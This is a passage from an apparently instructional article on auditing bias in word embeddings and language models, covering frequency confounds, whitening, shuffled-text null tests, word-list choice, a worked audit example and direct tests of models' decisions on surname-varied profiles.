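Whitening keeps all the information about frequency, because anyone who knows μ and Σ can reverse it. A linear regression can therefore predict a word's frequency from the whitened vectors exactly as well as from the original ones. But whitening changes how much frequency contributes to the cosine. Suppose a direction that tracks frequency holds 10% of the total variance in an embedding with 300 directions. After whitening, it holds 0.33%, and the frequency shift will usually shrink. If it held only 0.1% at first, whitening more than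 triples its share. Anisotropy and frequency shift are also different problems. Word2vec's average cosine was only 0.059 before whitening, yet skip-gram vectors trained on the same news text give the most common words male scores.

Whitening probably does reduce the shift in static embeddings, since frequency is prominent in their leading directions. In *Examining the effect of whitening on static and contextualized word embeddings*, Sasaki, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) concluded that whitening removes a frequency bias from static embeddings but has some other effect on contextual ones. They used sentence similarity, not bias tests. Six of the eight race effects that vanished were in contextual models, so their finding gives little reason to blame frequency for most of the eight.

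Noise is another possible explanation. Whitening enlarges the directions in which vectors vary least, and some of these may contain little except random error. The scores of rare names would then scatter more, which lowers d even if the association is real. But rare names can't fully explain the drop, because in word2vec the effect for mathematics and arts fell from 0.97 to 0.09, and most of those words are fairly common.

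How an auditor estimates μ and Σ also matters. For the static models, Ono and colleagues sampled words from the vocabulary, so *the* counted no more than a very rare word. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each word by its frequency. On a standard test of sentence similarity, plain GloVe vectors scored 46.2. The score rose to 52.2 with ordinary whitening, 54.3 with the leading components removed, and 66.9 with frequency-weighted whitening. Frequency weighting may help a bias test less, because part of its benefit comes from giving informative rare words longer vectors. Vector length affects a sentence vector averaged from its words, but not the cosine between two single words.

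Retraining on shuffled text would be a better check. If whitened scores still vary with frequency when the text contains no real associations, the correction has failed. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, used shuffled text to test which geometric properties of embeddings come from co-occurrence. Neighbouring vectors spread out in far fewer directions in real embeddings than in random vectors with the same variances and correlations. Embeddings trained on shuffled text kept at most 13% of this difference, so it depends mostly on which words occur together. Quigley also found that some of the tightest clusters in public embeddings consist of words of similar frequency. Whitening moves the words in such a cluster together, so it can stretch or squeeze the cluster but doesn't break it up.

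Shuffled and ordinary text can give similar results for different reasons. Quigley also measured how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Shuffled skip-gram reproduced 91% of the excess overlap found in the normal version. But its overlap came from hubs, words that are close neighbours of very many others, and the normal version had few of them.

### Evidence that no correction can add

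All these corrections rearrange or reweight the evidence already in the text. If a name occurs four times near pleasant words and four times near unpleasant ones, those eight co-occurrences are the only direct evidence of how the writers saw people with that name, and they are consistent with a strong association in either direction. Matching the reference words prevents one kind of error in interpreting the co-occurrences, and whitening changes how much each part of the name's vector counts, but neither adds evidence about the writers' views.

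Copying the documents can even hide the problem. A hundred copies turn 4 and 4 co-occurrences into 400 and 400, which lowers the calculated standard error of the PMI score to 0.07. The real standard error is still 0.71, because the copies repeat the same sentences. An auditor who balances counts by copying documents has to calculate the error from the original text.

Some methods compensate for the lack of text about a rare name by using other information. FastText uses words with similar spellings, and a contextual model uses the sentence around the name. This can make the vector more stable, but the score then partly reflects similarly spelled names or similar sentences. Averaging over many names helps only if the auditor wants a result for the group. To learn what writers associate with a single rare name, the auditor needs more text that mentions it.

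## Carrying out an audit that takes frequency into account

An auditor should count how often each word occurs and finalize the word lists before computing any score. To be convincing, a score must be larger than frequency alone would produce, and it must persist when the words compared are equally common. If the data are too noisy to tell, the auditor should report the result as "inconclusive", not "no bias". Embedding scores are also a poor guide to how an application treats people, so an audit of a product has to test the product's decisions.

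### Stating the question

The auditor first records whether the audit concerns a text or a product. Any effect of name frequency is an error in a study of what the text's writers believed, but it may be part of the harm that a hiring product does.

The auditor also has to set a margin in advance, below which an effect is too small to matter. No test gives a result of exactly zero, so without a margin no result can count as evidence that a bias is absent. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, set the margin at a tenth of a standard deviation before running the main tests of how surnames affect language models' decisions.

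### Counting the words and fixing the lists

The next step is to count every target and reference word in the embedding's training text. Standard software doesn't prompt auditors to do this. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a Python package that runs a WEAT from four word lists and a number of permutations, with no input for word counts. If the two sets of reference words differ a lot in frequency, the auditor should replace some of those words now, because frequency shift largely cancels when the sets match in frequency.

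The choice of words can change the result even when frequency plays no part. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. Seven of those papers had reused lists from earlier work. They took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in embeddings of online book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for reviews of romance novels but very different ones for reviews of history and biography. Whether the two genres seemed to portray women differently therefore depended on which list a researcher used. WEAT's permutation test cannot detect this because it only reshuffles words already on the list.

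Some lists also contain words that bias the result in advance. Antoniak and Mimno found *mom* in a list for domestic work, and *cancer* and *poverty* in a list of unpleasant words. Writers may mention cancer more often near words for one group for medical reasons, not out of hostility.

An auditor can check whether an embedding separates two lists of words. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between two lists and measured the distance between the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. One pair of lists for women and men, with words such as *sister* and *brother*, scored 0.91. Another pair, with words such as *sororal* and *fraternal*, scored 0.38, perhaps partly because such words are rare. Two lists of supposedly Black and White surnames, both of which included *Harris* and *Robinson*, scored 0.05. This check doesn't reveal the audit's result, so the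 auditor can safely use it to improve the lists.

The words within a list should also behave alike. In their study of retrained embeddings, Du and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha. They scored each word in a list against 23 gender pairs and computed

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

where t is the number of words and the variances are taken across the gender pairs. If eight words have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.3 with one another, α is 0.77. With an average correlation of 0.1, it is 0.47. Values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable, and most lists reached that level. But the mathematics list was consistent in posts from a science forum and often inconsistent in posts from a history forum, so a list that worked in one text needs a new check in another. A high α doesn't rule out frequency shift, which can move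 all the words in a list together.

Translated word lists need particular care. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that the Spanish version of the WEAT kept names such as *Amy*, which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. Nearly all its nouns for science and art were also grammatically feminine, which affects their vectors. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

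Once the lists are final, the auditor saves them together with the scoring formula. Du and colleagues compared three formulas, including the usual difference between cosines. The three sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, but the formulas agreed poorly on most individual words. An auditor who picks a formula after seeing the scores can therefore change which words look biased.

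### Checking agreement and scoring

Before looking at the main result, the auditor compares the embedding's scores with human ratings in each frequency band. The ratings should measure the belief the audit is about, such as how pleasant people find each name. If agreement is low for rare names, a failure to find bias among them is weak evidence that there is none.

Dropping the rare names at this point can distort the result. Vallebueno and colleagues measured how closely twentieth-century American text linked Asian surnames with words for outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. The association was stronger for more frequent surnames. They suggest that the most frequent names, such as *Mao*, mostly referred to historical figures, who don't represent Asian people in general. They kept all the surnames and let the uncertainty of the rare ones widen the interval around the average.

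The auditor then computes the score, recording the plain gap between the two sets' average scores as well as d, which noise shrinks.

### Shuffling and retraining

To find out what test results word frequency alone can produce, the auditor shuffles the words of the training text, retrains the embedding and runs the same test with the same word lists. The auditor has to repeat this many times, because the number of shuffled copies limits how low the p-value can be. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05.

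To estimate the noise, the auditor retrains the embeddings on documents resampled from the original text. For a text that keeps growing, such as a news site, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* also suggests comparing embeddings trained on versions collected at different times. It warns that variation in scores between training runs doesn't necessarily mean the test is unreliable, because the embeddings from different runs may contain different biases. An audit of a product should therefore test the exact version of the embeddings that the product uses.

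Retraining takes a lot of computation. For GloVe, Vallebueno and colleagues' method takes less, because it gives an interval for a bias score from a single embedding, provided the auditor has the co-occurrence counts. It fails for words with too few different neighbours, but it works for more words when the vectors are shorter. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, it worked for 36% of words with vectors of 300 numbers and 96% with vectors of 50.

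Finally, the auditor repeats the test with target words of similar frequency. This usually means using the most common names from the rarer set and the least common from the more common set, so the matched lists are short and the result is less precise.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a publisher wants to know whether the writers in its news archive associated one group's names with unpleasant words. The auditor has 40 names for each of two groups, with median counts of 40,000 and 900, and has decided in advance that a d between −0.2 and 0.2 is too small to matter.

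| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement with human ratings, common names | 0.60 |
| Agreement with human ratings, rare names | 0.25 |
| d with all the names | 0.9 (p < 0.001) |
| d in 20 shuffled copies of the archive | mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 |
| d with 12 matched names per group | 0.4 (95% interval −0.4 to 1.2) |

Frequency could explain much of the first d, which would otherwise look like strong evidence against the writers. One set of names is 44 times as common as the other, and shuffled text, which contains no opinions, gives an average d of 0.5.

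Frequency may not explain all of the measured bias. The original d is two standard deviations above the shuffled average, and only about 2% of shuffled copies would give a value that high. But d is the gap divided by the spread of the scores, and the spread is often narrower in shuffled text, so the auditor can't subtract the shuffled average of 0.5 from the original 0.9 and report a real bias of 0.4. If the original gap is 0.045 and the spread is 0.05, d is 0.9. A shuffled gap of 0.010 with a spread of 0.02 gives a d of 0.5. Frequency then seems to account for more than half of the effect if the auditor compares the d values, but less than a quarter if the auditor compares the gaps.

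The matched names avoid most of this problem, but there are too few of them. For sets of n words each, the standard error of a small d is roughly √(2/n), or 0.41 with 12 names per set. The interval from −0.4 to 1.2 includes both zero and the original effect of 0.9, so the matched test can't rule out that all of that effect was real. If the writers' true bias gave a d of 0.5, a test this small would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

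Noise also makes the matched d too low. If the auditor trains embeddings on two separate samples of the archive and the matched names' scores correlate at 0.4, only about 40% of the variation in those scores is real. Without the noise, the matched d of 0.4 would be about 0.4 / √0.4, or 0.6. The poor agreement for rare names also suggests that their scores are noisy. With 40 names, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.07 to 0.52, so the scores may have almost nothing to do with how people see those names.

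The audit is inconclusive. The matched test found nothing significant, but it could easily have missed a large bias, so the auditor can't conclude that the archive is unbiased. The first d isn't enough to show that the writers were biased either, since unequal counts alone can produce a high value.

Concluding that there is "no bias large enough to matter" would take far more data. The usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval for d to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if the estimated d were exactly zero, this would take about 135 matched names per group. Few groups have that many distinctive names of similar frequency, so many audits of names can't reach this conclusion.

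### When the training text or the counts are unavailable

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, but the auditor can estimate word counts from a large public collection, as Wilson and Caliskan did with Dolma. It is safer to use two collections of different kinds and to treat names as matched only if they have similar counts in both. If the developer publishes the model's vocabulary, the auditor can also check how the model splits each name, since names split into many pieces are probably rare.

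Without the commercial model's training text, the auditor can't shuffle that text or retrain the model. Training a separate embedding on shuffled Wikipedia shows how that embedding method responds to frequency, but the commercial model may respond differently. If the model returns vectors, the auditor can still whiten them, because the correction can be estimated from public text, as Ono and colleagues do with 100,000 samples. However, whitening can't show whether frequency caused a result.

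A better substitute is a control group of names that are just as rare but don't carry the stereotype. Abdullah X compared ten surnames associated with the Chilean elite with ten common surnames and ten rare ones. Eight language models divided 100 points among levels of social status for each name, for example by guessing the prestige of the person's university. All eight gave the elite names 8 to 62 more high-status points than the rare names, so rarity alone can't explain the association. The control is imperfect because a surname that is rare in Chile may be common in a model's training text, for instance if a famous person has it.

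If even this isn't possible, the auditor can report that the model's vectors place two groups of names differently, but not why.

### Do embedding scores predict how an application behaves?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether embeddings with higher WEAT scores lead to more biased applications. They made embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by deleting sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, and built hundreds of applications with them. Some did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

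Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in programs using the embeddings that held across tasks, methods and languages. Coreference programs built with word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built with FastText showed none. The unaltered embeddings could produce opposite biases from the same kind of text. With FastText, the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The researchers advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, though they still consider it useful for describing human texts.

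In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) argue that the earlier comparison was often unfair. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as mathematics and art, while the coreference test covered jobs such as doctor and secretary. Katô and Miyao took the WEAT words from the application tests themselves and repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings.

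| Application test | WEAT words | Correlation with the application's bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference | Standard gender lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Coreference | Jobs and pronouns from the test | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech | Words from the hate-speech data | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The objection is right for coreference, where matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong. But matching hardly helped with hate speech, so the objection isn't a general defence of the WEAT. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet with a hateful word in it isn't necessarily hate speech, so the vectors of single words are less useful for detecting it. The high correlations may also overstate how well the WEAT works in practice, because the 45 embeddings had been altered to cover a wide range of bias. Ordinary embeddings probably differ less in bias, and a narrower range lowers a correlation.

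Even a strong correlation doesn't mean a score of zero is safe. When the WEAT score was 0, the coreference programs still performed better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of data matters for language models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that the link between a model's internal bias and its behaviour vanished (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured the two on different data sets. None of these studies seems to have tested whether the link is weaker for rare words, though noise in those words' scores would probably weaken it.

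### Testing decisions directly

An auditor who wants to know how a product treats people should test the product's decisions directly, whatever the embedding scores are. This test is also the best next step when an embedding audit of a product is inconclusive, and it doesn't require the training text or the vectors.

Abdullah X's study includes such a test, in which the same eight models scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared several times, with the same qualifications but a different name each time. The table compares the elite names' lead over common names in the status task with their lead in the decisions.

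| Model | Status lead (points) | Decision lead (standard deviations) | Within the ±0.10 margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | Uncertain |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | Uncertain |
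| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | Uncertain |

Gemini had the strongest association but practically no difference in its decisions, so an auditor who measured only the association would have worried about the wrong model. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.20, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. A finer comparison across 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of 0.07, which makes a strong link unlikely.

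The last column also shows why the margin is useful. The difference was not significant for either Claude or GPT-5.4 Mini, but only Claude's result was precise enough to count as evidence that the effect is small. Llama's difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), but its interval extended beyond the margin, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

A direct test should include rare names and profiles without any name. Qwen scored profiles with elite names 2.7 points lower than profiles without names, those with common names 3.3 points lower, and those with rare names 5.8 points lower. The intervals for common and rare names overlap, so this is only a hint that rarity lowers scores, but a comparison of elite and common names alone would not have shown it. The results apply only to the prompts and tasks in the test. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some of the tests in English and with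 a different provider, but the study exceeded its preset spending limit.

### What to report

Readers often can't check a published audit. When Antoniak and Mimno collected their word lists, they found some only inside program code and others in sources that contradicted one another. For one paper, they couldn't find the full list at all. A report on an audit should include:

- the question, the margin and the date on which the auditor fixed them
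- every word list with its source, and every word left out, with the reason
- the count of each word, and the text in which the auditor counted it
- the exact embedding or model, its training settings and the scoring formula
- agreement with human ratings in each frequency band, with the number of words and an interval
- the gap and d for the original, shuffled and matched tests, and how much they varied between retrained embeddings
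- every correction the auditor tried, including those that changed nothing

Auditors should also test whether the difference between two biases is significant before calling one stronger. In Vallebueno and colleagues' American texts, d was higher for the stereotype about careers and family than for the one about science and the arts, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Auditors should test changes over time too. When Vallebueno and colleagues estimated the bias against Asian surnames separately for each decade, they found no significant trend, and they recommend the same check for the trends that Garg and colleagues reported.
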